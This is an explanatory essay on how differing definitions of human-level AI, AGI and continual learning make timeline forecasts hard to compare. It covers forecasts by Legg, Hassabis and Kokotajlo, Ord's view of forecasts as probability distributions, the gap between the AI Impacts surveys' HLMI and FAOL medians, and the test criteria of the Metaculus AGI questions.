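# Defining human-level AI and continual learning so that timeline forecasts can be compared

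## Why a forecast date depends on its target

Human-level artificial intelligence is a loose name for AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. The more technical term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), for which no agreed test exists. An AI timeline forecast estimates when such a milestone will arrive, and governments, investors and AI companies plan around these forecasts. Published dates range from years already past to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they use the same words for different events.

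The meaning of "AGI" has drifted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces the term to a small community of researchers who still aimed to build thinking machines during the 1990s, when the field was at a low point. They expected machines to reach human level and then surpass it, and they called the higher level artificial superintelligence. Business leaders later adopted the term "AGI", and many people now use it to mean superintelligence.

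Two forecasts from 2026 of when AGI will arrive are decades apart. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) dates the change to 25 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which the median forecast among the panel's experts was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

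These dates are for different events. Legg's starting figure of 50% was for what he calls "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The panel's date was for a product on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet Legg's description for years without meeting the panel's, because most people cannot draft a merger agreement or read a brain scan.

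Different definitions do not explain the whole gap. Legg also forecasts "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, at least sixteen years before the panel's median. Full AGI also seems to require more ability than the panel's target, although the panel adds conditions on price and availability.

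Forecasts that agree on a date can also have different targets. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, gave 2028 or 2029 in October 2026. That agrees with Legg's date, but Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and check whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Legg's vocabulary, a system that passed would be much closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, so Hassabis would be the more optimistic of the two.

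### A forecast is a distribution

A timeline forecast spreads probability over many possible dates. *F(t)* is the probability that the event has happened by the end of year *t*. *F* cannot fall over time, and it may never reach 100%, because the event may never happen. The median is the year when *F* passes 50%, and the mode is the most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the year when *F* passes 10% to the year when it passes 90%.

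Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the time of the essay, his most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution has a long right tail because the event cannot happen before the forecast is made but could happen decades after the most likely year.

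Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AGI would come within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years, so "2030" is a poor summary of his forecast. Someone who hears only that he expects AGI in four years will probably think of a range of something like three to five years. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would be relying on an outcome that Kokotajlo gave a 65% chance of not happening.

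People with similar probability distributions can sound as if they disagree. One stresses that the world could change within a few years, because the possibility is serious even at modest odds. Another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord holds that both statements are true on his own distribution for transformative AI, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. A quoted year may be a median, a mode or an early scenario that the forecaster wanted people to take seriously. *AI 2027* describes an early scenario of this kind. The year 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median by the time of writing, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction.

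A probability is only useful if someone can later tell whether the event took place. Forecasters call turning a vague target into conditions that an observer could check "operationalisation", and they call the written rules for declaring a question answered its "resolution criteria". The October 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that this prediction comes with no definition. The omission is odd because the report grades its own past predictions with some care. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Its rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, which can't be applied to "AGI 2027"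 because that prediction has no conditions.

Ord thinks a vague term can be useful while its target is far away. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers planning their route from the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud, and can pack ropes for it, even though no exact step takes them in. The concept becomes less useful when the mist begins to thicken and they argue about whether they have arrived. On this account, a loose definition did little harm when AGI seemed half a century away, but does more harm now that some people say it has already come.

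### The choices inside "human-level"

Well-known definitions of human-level AI differ widely. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to a document by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. The same document describes a 2023 Google DeepMind scheme with five levels, from AI that matches unskilled people to AI that outperforms all skilled ones. The AI Impacts surveys of thousands of AI researchers define "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Kokotajlo's target is called top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI.

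Anyone who wants to turn "human-level" into a checkable target has to settle at least the six matters below.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which human? | A typical person, as in Legg's minimal AGI | The best expert in each field, as in TED-AI |
| Which tasks? | Most paid work, as in OpenAI's charter | Every task, physical ones included, as in the AI Impacts surveys |
| At what cost and speed? | Up to five times the cost of human labour, as in the expert panel's definition | More cheaply than a human worker, as in the AI Impacts surveys |
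| How reliably? | A correct result in half of all attempts | A correct result in 99 attempts out of 100, as a payroll office might want |
| One system or several? | A separate machine for each occupation | One system for all of them, as in the expert panel's definition |
| Who judges? | The forecasters, by majority vote, as on the expert panel | Testers who search for weak points for months, as Legg proposes |

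Some of these choices involve further choices. The human standard can rise over time, since a lawyer who works with AI tools may get more done each year. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by fixing the comparison at the performance of professionals in 2025. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, note that OpenAI's wording does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means. "Most" could be measured by tasks, hours or wages, and a machine that did all of the world's routine typing would score very differently on each measure.

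A forecast date depends on how reliable the AI must be. METR measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. The same model can complete only shorter tasks at a higher success rate, so a forecast of "AI that can do a day's work" is ambiguous unless it states the rate.

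A definition also has to specify whether a model and the programs it calls count as one system, since language models can already use other programs to make up for their weaknesses, as Musser observes. To decide whether a system qualifies, some definitions use an economic measure instead of expert opinion. METR lists two of these, 100 billion dollars in profits and 10% growth in world output. Such figures are easy to check, but they depend on prices, competition and law as well as on what the machine can do.

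### Why uneven abilities rule out a single date

These choices would matter little if AI improved at everything together. Suppose that AI matches the chosen human at task *i* on date *Tᵢ*. A forecast for "every task" is a forecast of the latest of these dates, one for "most tasks" is a forecast of when more than half of them have passed, and one for "some field" is a forecast of the earliest. If all the *Tᵢ* fell within two years, the three forecasts would differ by at most two years. If the *Tᵢ* are spread over thirty years, the forecasts for "some field" and "every task" can be thirty years apart, even between people who agree on every *Tᵢ*. The interview summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* includes the assumption that capabilities arrive together in its list of fourteen common errors.

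The evidence so far suggests a wide spread. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude over about six weeks. Few human mathematicians have ever contributed to a result this important. The first version was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks logical steps mechanically. VentureBeat reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, still lists the problem as open.

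The same generation of systems has much more ordinary weaknesses. Hassabis said in April that models which solve difficult mathematics still make basic logical mistakes and lose track of information over long tasks, according to Tom's Guide. Six months later Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, called AI capabilities "spiky". NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports his view that the models are already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but can still fall short in common sense. These are impressions rather than measurements, and particular lapses may disappear with the next model. But both men know the systems well, and neither is sceptical about near dates.

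AI's abilities can also be uneven within a single field. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord argued that a mathematician's work includes choosing which questions are worth asking and building new theories in which to ask them, and he doubted that AI could do either. Four months later, AI had produced far more impressive proofs, but VentureBeat still described people as setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies. AI may therefore become "as good as a mathematician" at different parts of the job on different dates.

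Sarma and colleagues allow that AI may remain exceptional in some domains while it struggles in others. If so, by the time AI matches a typical person at its worst task, it will be far better than any person at its best ones, and there will have been no point at which the two were generally equal. Musser distinguishes the breadth of an AI's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. People who give most weight to breadth can hold that AGI arrived years ago, while people who give most weight to level can disagree about the same machines.

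### Capability, deployment and social change

Even when forecasters fully specify a capability, their dates may refer to different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate three. The first is existence, when a system with the capability runs somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when businesses and the public have the capability in widely used products and in their daily work. The third begins when AI measurably affects productivity, employment, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

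Their example is a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. The two appear to disagree by fifteen years, but both may be correct, because AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. A lag of that size has a precedent. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first installations.

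How far the precedent applies to AI is uncertain. Factories had to buy new motors, but a company can offer new software worldwide over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help speed its own adoption. But law, regulation or strategy may keep a finished system inside the company that made it. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that the historical gaps will hold, though they still use the stages to ask what a forecaster means.

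The definitions discussed so far can be sorted by stage. Legg's minimal AGI belongs to the first stage. The expert panel's AGI must be commercially available and stay under a price limit, which moves its date towards the second. A threshold of 10% growth in world output belongs to the third. Ord's transformative AI spans more than one stage, because the power to take over the world is a capability and a doubled rate of scientific progress is an effect.

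### Performance now and the ability to learn

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and the company that runs the model normally leaves them fixed afterwards. If a user supplies a manual or a few worked examples, the model will often do the task better, an effect researchers call in-context learning. But its weights do not change, so the benefit ends when the material is no longer part of the input. A new employee, by contrast, learns over several months which clients pay late, which colleagues to ask and which of her own habits cause trouble, and she keeps what she has learned. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, although researchers define it in several ways. Hassabis counts it among the problems that remain to be solved before AGI.

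"Human-level" can therefore refer to how well a system performs now or to how well it learns, and a system can do either well without the other. A company might train a model on so many past tax returns that it works like an accountant with twenty years' experience, yet the model might make the same mistake for the same client every spring. Ord described the opposite case to Wiblin, imagining a superintelligent system that emerges from a data centre like an extraordinarily bright graduate. It would be the best applicant for an entry-level job in journalism, finance or politics. It would not know Apple's culture, have the trust of the people there or have lived through a business cycle, so it would not be ready to run the company, though Ord would not call it less intelligent for that.

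Existing definitions differ in how they treat learning. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, TED-AI covers learning new skills along with other cognitive tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's target consists entirely of learning on the job as well as a person does. The expert panel's definition mentions only results, but it compares AI with professionals whose results come from years of practice. It therefore leaves open whether a system with fixed weights could ever match them.

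The choice of target can change a forecast date by many years. Ord guesses that a highly intelligent system could take anywhere from six months to twenty years after joining a company to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Pooling experience across many copies or using simulations might shorten this delay, but no number of copies can learn from events that have not happened yet. Two forecasters could agree on when Ord's graduate will exist and still publish dates two decades apart if one is forecasting the graduate and the other the chief executive.

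## The AI Impacts surveys: all tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Each time, some respondents have said when they expect machines to outdo people at every task, and others have said when they expect machines to do so in every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though the two targets look almost the same.

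### Who answered, and how the answers became one forecast

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published in leading AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The number rose in 2023 because the survey covered more venues. The 2022 survey went to authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. People from the new venues held much the same opinions as people from the old ones, so adding venues probably does not account for the change in the forecasts. Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

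The respondents know AI research but have no special training in forecasting, so Grace and colleagues count their predictions as one piece of evidence and warn against treating them as a reliable guide to the future.

Each respondent got a random subset of the questions, to keep the questionnaire short. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks and 774 answered the one about all occupations. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar in outlook, so a gap of several decades between their answers almost certainly comes from the difference between the questions.

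Everyone who dated a milestone supplied three points on a curve, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. This is a standard family of curves that start at zero and can have a long right tail. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the fitted probability for respondent *i* that the event has happened by year *t*, the combined forecast of *n* respondents is the plain average:

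*F(t)* = (*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*) / *n*

The published median is the year when this average reaches 50%, which may differ from a typical respondent's median. For example, if four people in ten are certain that the event will happen by 2040 and the other six give it a 20% chance, the average for 2040 is 52%. The combined median is therefore 2040 or earlier, even though most of the group think the event is unlikely by that year.

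A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually, so the method cannot represent the view that the event may never happen. This has little effect on a median of 2047 but more on a median of 2116, which depends heavily on the far ends of people's curves. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that Tom Adamczewski had reanalysed the 2023 answers and released his code, so readers can try other methods.

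### The two definitions, clause by clause

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines could do its work better and more cheaply than human workers. The table compares the two questions as respondents saw them in 2023.

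| Element | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Help from people | None ("unaided machines") | None ("unaided machines") |
| Standard | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | The same words |
| What to leave out | Anything where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury | The same |
| Possible or in use | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same words |
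| Assumption about the world | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions about jobs beforehand | None | Four named occupations, then one that the respondent expects to be among the last |

HLMI and FAOL both include manual work. Neither requires a single system that can do everything, so a separate machine for each job would be enough. Several other targets in use differ on these points.

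If the definitions are read literally, FAOL cannot come much later than HLMI. The FAOL definition ends with the condition that for any occupation "machines could be built to carry out the task", so it treats a whole occupation as one task. If dentistry is a task, machines that can do every task can do dentistry, so HLMI implies FAOL. The same is nearly true if dentistry is a bundle of tasks, because deciding which of them to do next is also a task. FAOL may even be slightly easier to reach, since it requires only that somebody could build the machines. The probability of FAOL by any given date should therefore be at least about as high as that of HLMI.

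### A gap of 69 years and a shift of 13

Respondents have put FAOL far later than HLMI in every survey. The last row of the table covers the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The medians in that row come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL | Gap in years |
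|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts give the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059, the figure AI Impacts first published. A footnote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the later journal paper, attributes the difference from the later figure to small changes in the code and better data cleaning.

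Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Among the respondents whose answers Grace and colleagues could test directly, a difference that large would arise about once in ten thousand times if opinion had not changed. Yet the gap between the HLMI and FAOL medians within the 2023 survey is more than five times as large as that 13-year shift. Depending on which median they quote, writers can therefore cite the same survey to report that AI researchers expect human-level AI before the middle of this century or in the next one.

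The FAOL median also looks much less stable than the HLMI median, since it moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This is partly because it was further away to begin with. Measured from the date of each survey, the HLMI median fell from 37 years away to 24 and the FAOL median from about 142 to 93, both drops of about a third. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI median moved one year earlier while the FAOL median moved 28 years later, which is odd if both questions measure the same expectation.

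Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, but forecasts for concrete tasks moved far less. For the 32 tasks included in both surveys, the median dates moved earlier by only one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move than the HLMI date did.

The 10% dates for HLMI and FAOL are closer together than the medians. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of ten years. Measured in years from 2023, though, FAOL was still three and a half times as distant as HLMI at the 10% level, compared with nearly four times at the 50% level.

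### Why occupations might come later than tasks

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what explains it. The whole gap is a wording effect if HLMI and FAOL are the same event, but some of it may reflect real beliefs about what will be difficult for machines if respondents understood them as different events. The preprint lists several possible causes, and other answers in the survey give some evidence about each.

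The word "task" may bring to mind something small and well specified, such as folding a shirt or writing a history essay. A job also includes duties that nobody has written down, like noticing that a colleague is about to make an expensive mistake. This fits the answers about single occupations. Respondents expected surgeons and AI researchers to become replaceable after machines could do all 39 tasks in the survey, and even after HLMI, which by definition covers everything a surgeon or an AI researcher does.

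Other answers make it hard to believe that respondents expect whole jobs to take AI many decades longer than tasks. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely AI would be to become vastly better than humans across all professions within a given time after HLMI arrived. The median answers were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. "Vastly better" is a higher standard than the "better" in the definition of FAOL. Yet if HLMI arrived in 2047, these answers would make it more likely than not that AI met the higher standard by 2077, almost forty years before the median date for FAOL. The question mentions professions, so mentioning jobs doesn't always push respondents' dates into the next century.

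The preprint also suggests that respondents may have counted manual skill as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. Their answers to an earlier question are evidence against this. Before dating FAOL, they named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues classed 91 of the answers under computing and mathematics, 77 under the sciences, 56 under healthcare, 49 under management and 39 under the arts, entertainment, sport and media. Surgeons and nurses need manual skill, but most of the other jobs in these groups are desk work, and the largest group is close to the respondents' own field. Respondents also gave a median of 17 years for wiring a new house, a manual task, which is seven years sooner than their median for HLMI.

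Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents forecasting FAOL could allow for a world war or an economic collapse. The HLMI forecast rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, which puts it at roughly 30% in 2037, when the FAOL forecast is 10%. If disruption were the only difference between the questions, respondents would have had to see at least a two-in-three chance of a major setback to science within those fourteen years to bring 30% down to 10%. Grace and colleagues do not highlight such a finding, and the missing instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

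The order of the questions could have had a larger effect. Before people dated FAOL, they had already thought about truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and then about an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just decided that machines will not be able to replace managers until 2100 cannot consistently give an earlier date for FAOL. People who dated HLMI were not reminded of the hardest cases in this way. The order cannot explain the whole gap, since respondents had already given late dates for surgeons and AI researchers before they considered the last occupation. Even if the order did make the FAOL date later, that date may be the better forecast, because thinking through difficult examples may work better than reacting to the phrase "every task".

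Respondents asked about "full automation of labour" may also have forecast when businesses would replace their workers, while those asked about HLMI forecast when machines could do the work. Both definitions include the instruction to think about feasibility, but "full automation of labour" sounds like a world where people have stopped working. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that it "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's text. If forecasting specialists can make this mistake, so can a respondent hurrying through a questionnaire.

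In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a related reading, that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or expect that someone somewhere will still be able to do some work. Because FAOL covers every occupation, one protected profession would delay it for as long as the protection lasted.

Confusion between feasibility and adoption could produce a gap of many decades, but only if many respondents made this mistake and expected adoption to be very slow. The medians are 69 years apart, much longer than the two to four decades factories took to become more productive through electricity. If everyone had added the same delay, the 10% dates would also be 69 years apart. They are only ten years apart, so respondents who made this mistake would need to have had very different delays in mind.

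Random assignment shows that the differences between the questions together affect the answers, but the published answers don't show how much each difference contributes. Everyone who dated FAOL saw the word "occupation", answered questions about particular jobs first and did not get the instruction about disruption. Everyone who dated HLMI got the instruction, but did not see that word or answer those questions first. To separate the effects, AI Impacts would have to vary the three features independently, which takes eight versions of the question (2 × 2 × 2). Enough people answered about HLMI or FAOL in 2023 to have given each version about 300 respondents.

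Even those eight versions would not show which respondents had confused feasibility with adoption. AI Impacts could test this by asking whether a job counts as automated if machines could do it better and more cheaply but people still hold it. Until someone runs such tests, the strongest candidate explanations are the narrow picture that the word "task" brings to mind, the effect of thinking about hard cases first, and the confusion of feasibility with adoption. The evidence is weaker for the explanations based on manual work and the disruption clause.

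### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues also deliberately tested the effect of question wording, keeping the event and its definition the same. Half of the respondents received the fixed-probabilities version and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received the fixed-years version and estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each respondent had the same version throughout the questionnaire.

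A forecaster with a settled view would produce the same curve whether asked for years or for probabilities. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years should, when asked about the next 20 years, give a figure slightly above 50%. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put the median 17 years away, in about 2040, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives a combined median of 24 years.

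This 17-year effect is about a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but it is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It is also larger than the biggest reported difference between groups of respondents, which is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. A survey that used only one version of the question could have reported either 2040 or 2057 from the same population in the same month. The choice of version does not explain the shift between surveys, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of versions each time. Even the later 2023 figure of 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

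The fixed-years version causes another problem for FAOL. If the most distant date in the question is 50 years away, a respondent in 2023 gives no probability for any year after 2073. Suppose she says that FAOL has a 30% chance by then. The year when her probability reaches 50% has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve, and a small change in her three answers could move that year by decades. For respondents like her, a date such as 2116 depends partly on the choice of a gamma distribution. People who received the fixed-probabilities version could name any year, so they chose their distant dates themselves.

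Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how far AI in their own area had moved towards human level since they began working in it. If someone says that AI has covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it needs twenty more at the same speed. The median result of this calculation in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The comparison is rough, because one area should reach human level before all areas do, and because the calculation ignores the acceleration that most respondents said they had seen. Still, it gives some reason to treat the FAOL median as the more unusual of the two.

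### The fourth survey

The fourth survey used the same six venues as the third. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies (about 10%). After the researchers removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Their median forecast was 2042 for HLMI, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, and 2098 for FAOL, 18 years earlier. The median forecast for HLMI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024.

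The gap between the two targets is now 56 years, down from more than 60 in each of the earlier surveys, but it is still more than three times as long as the wait for HLMI. The researchers remain unsure why it is so large, and mention the definitions and how they asked the questions as partial causes.

The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts draws on. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, a sample with more of them would have given earlier dates.

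The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so "researchers expect HLMI by 2042" describes opinion at the end of 2024. Opinion may well have changed since.

### One abbreviation, several targets

The term HLMI predates the AI Impacts surveys and has not always meant "every task". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013, though it was posted online much later. It defines HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. A machine that matched an average accountant, teacher and driver but could not perform surgery might meet that definition. It would fail AI Impacts' definition, which allows no exceptions and requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers.

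Describing AI Impacts' figure of 2047 in Müller and Bostrom's wording therefore presents a date for every task as a date for most professions. The same forecasters should expect machines to be capable of most professions sooner, so the error makes AI researchers' timelines look longer than they are. It also distorts comparisons over time, because a trend from the 2012–2013 survey to those from 2016 onward would mix changes of opinion with a change in what was forecast.

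Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019, between AI Impacts' first two, but it has the same problem. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that they reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. The small shift in the median from 2061 to 2060 therefore comes from two surveys six years apart, with no directly comparable survey in between.

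## The Metaculus questions: human level as a set of tests

AI Impacts left its respondents to imagine what "every task" covers. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that anyone can join, uses lists of tests instead. Since 2020 it has hosted one question about the "first weakly general AI system" (the weak question) and another about the "first general AI system" (the strong question). In late October 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weak question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and 8 November 2030 for the strong question, from about 1,900.

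### What a system has to pass

The weak question opened on Metaculus in January 2020 under a more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and used the same tests to define AGI itself. According to its text, AGI is hard to define, and these tests set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on the site. The strong question followed in August 2020. Its text was copied in *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts.

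| Question | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize |
| Weak | Understanding sentences | At least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande |
| Weak | School mathematics | The 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working from images of the pages |
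| Weak | Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play |
| Strong | Conversation | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Strong | Robotics | Follow instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent |
| Strong | Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
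| Strong | Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark with the first answer |

In a Turing test, judges talk to a hidden machine and hidden people and try to tell which is which. The test is adversarial if the judges are told to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. To solve a Winograd problem, the reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "the vase would not go in the box because it was too small", "it" means the box. The SAT is an American university entrance exam.

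The two questions use different human standards. A typical university-educated person should find all the tests in the weak question easy. The tests in the strong question only have to be possible for "at least some humans", and the text does not require the same person to pass all four. Very few people could answer 90% of questions across dozens of academic subjects and also program well enough for the fourth test. A system that passes all four would therefore have a wider range of abilities than almost any individual.

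Either question can close when someone demonstrates a system that passes, or when its developers credibly state that it could. The question's author and two AI experts vote on disputed cases, and for the strong question they can also rule without a demonstration. The official date is the day the system's capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes much later, so the correct answer could be a date that has already passed. In the October copy of the weak question, a quarter of the probability fell before 23 September 2026. Some of that may come from people who had not updated old forecasts, and some from people who think an existing system already qualifies.

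### One system for every test

Both questions require "a single unified software system". Metaculus says the system should be able to talk about what it is doing, for example by explaining its answer to an SAT problem or naming the objects it sees during a game. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together to pass the tests. AI Impacts' definitions have no such requirement.

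The clause disqualifies some of the best game-playing programs. Go-Explore is a family of algorithms that save promising points in a game and return to them to explore further. It has achieved superhuman results in Atari games that are hard to explore, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it relies heavily on rules its designers wrote by hand. It also cannot hold a conversation or solve an SAT problem.

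Current systems make the clause harder to apply. Suppose a language model writes a small learning program, trains it on the game and reports on its progress. The model can explain everything, as the clause requires, but the separate program has done the learning. Metaculus does not specify whether such a program is part of the system or one of the "sub-systems" that the clause is meant to exclude, so the three voters would probably have to decide.

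### The weak question and an old video game

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak tests as passed, with only the Atari game left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT. Since his list names a different model for each test, it does not show that one system can pass all three, although newer and stronger models probably could.

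Judging whether these tests have been passed is harder than the list suggests. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, was last held in 2019, so nobody can win its silver medal now, and someone has to judge which other tests are "of the type" that would have won it. Crediting GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test is generous, because the model scored well below 90% on Winogrande. The SAT mathematics test originally also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers who train models on much of the public internet could hardly guarantee that, and Metaculus later dropped the condition. If the condition had stayed, the test might have remained unpassed even after models could do the mathematics.

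*Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult for learning programs because a player has to make many correct moves before earning any reward. It is also the only one of the eight tests that limits how much a system may practise; the other seven measure what a system can do, however much training it has had. But the criterion does not define "learn". A language model may have read descriptions of all 24 rooms during training, and a person who had memorised a guide would not be learning the game in the usual sense.

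Evidence on how well language models play games is mixed. In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, the games researcher Julian Togelius reports that every model failed an updated version of a seven-year-old game benchmark. In a more recent and more encouraging case, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze got OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to finish the three-dimensional puzzle game *Portal*, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The game stayed paused while the model thought, and resumed only to carry out each planned sequence of inputs. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls.

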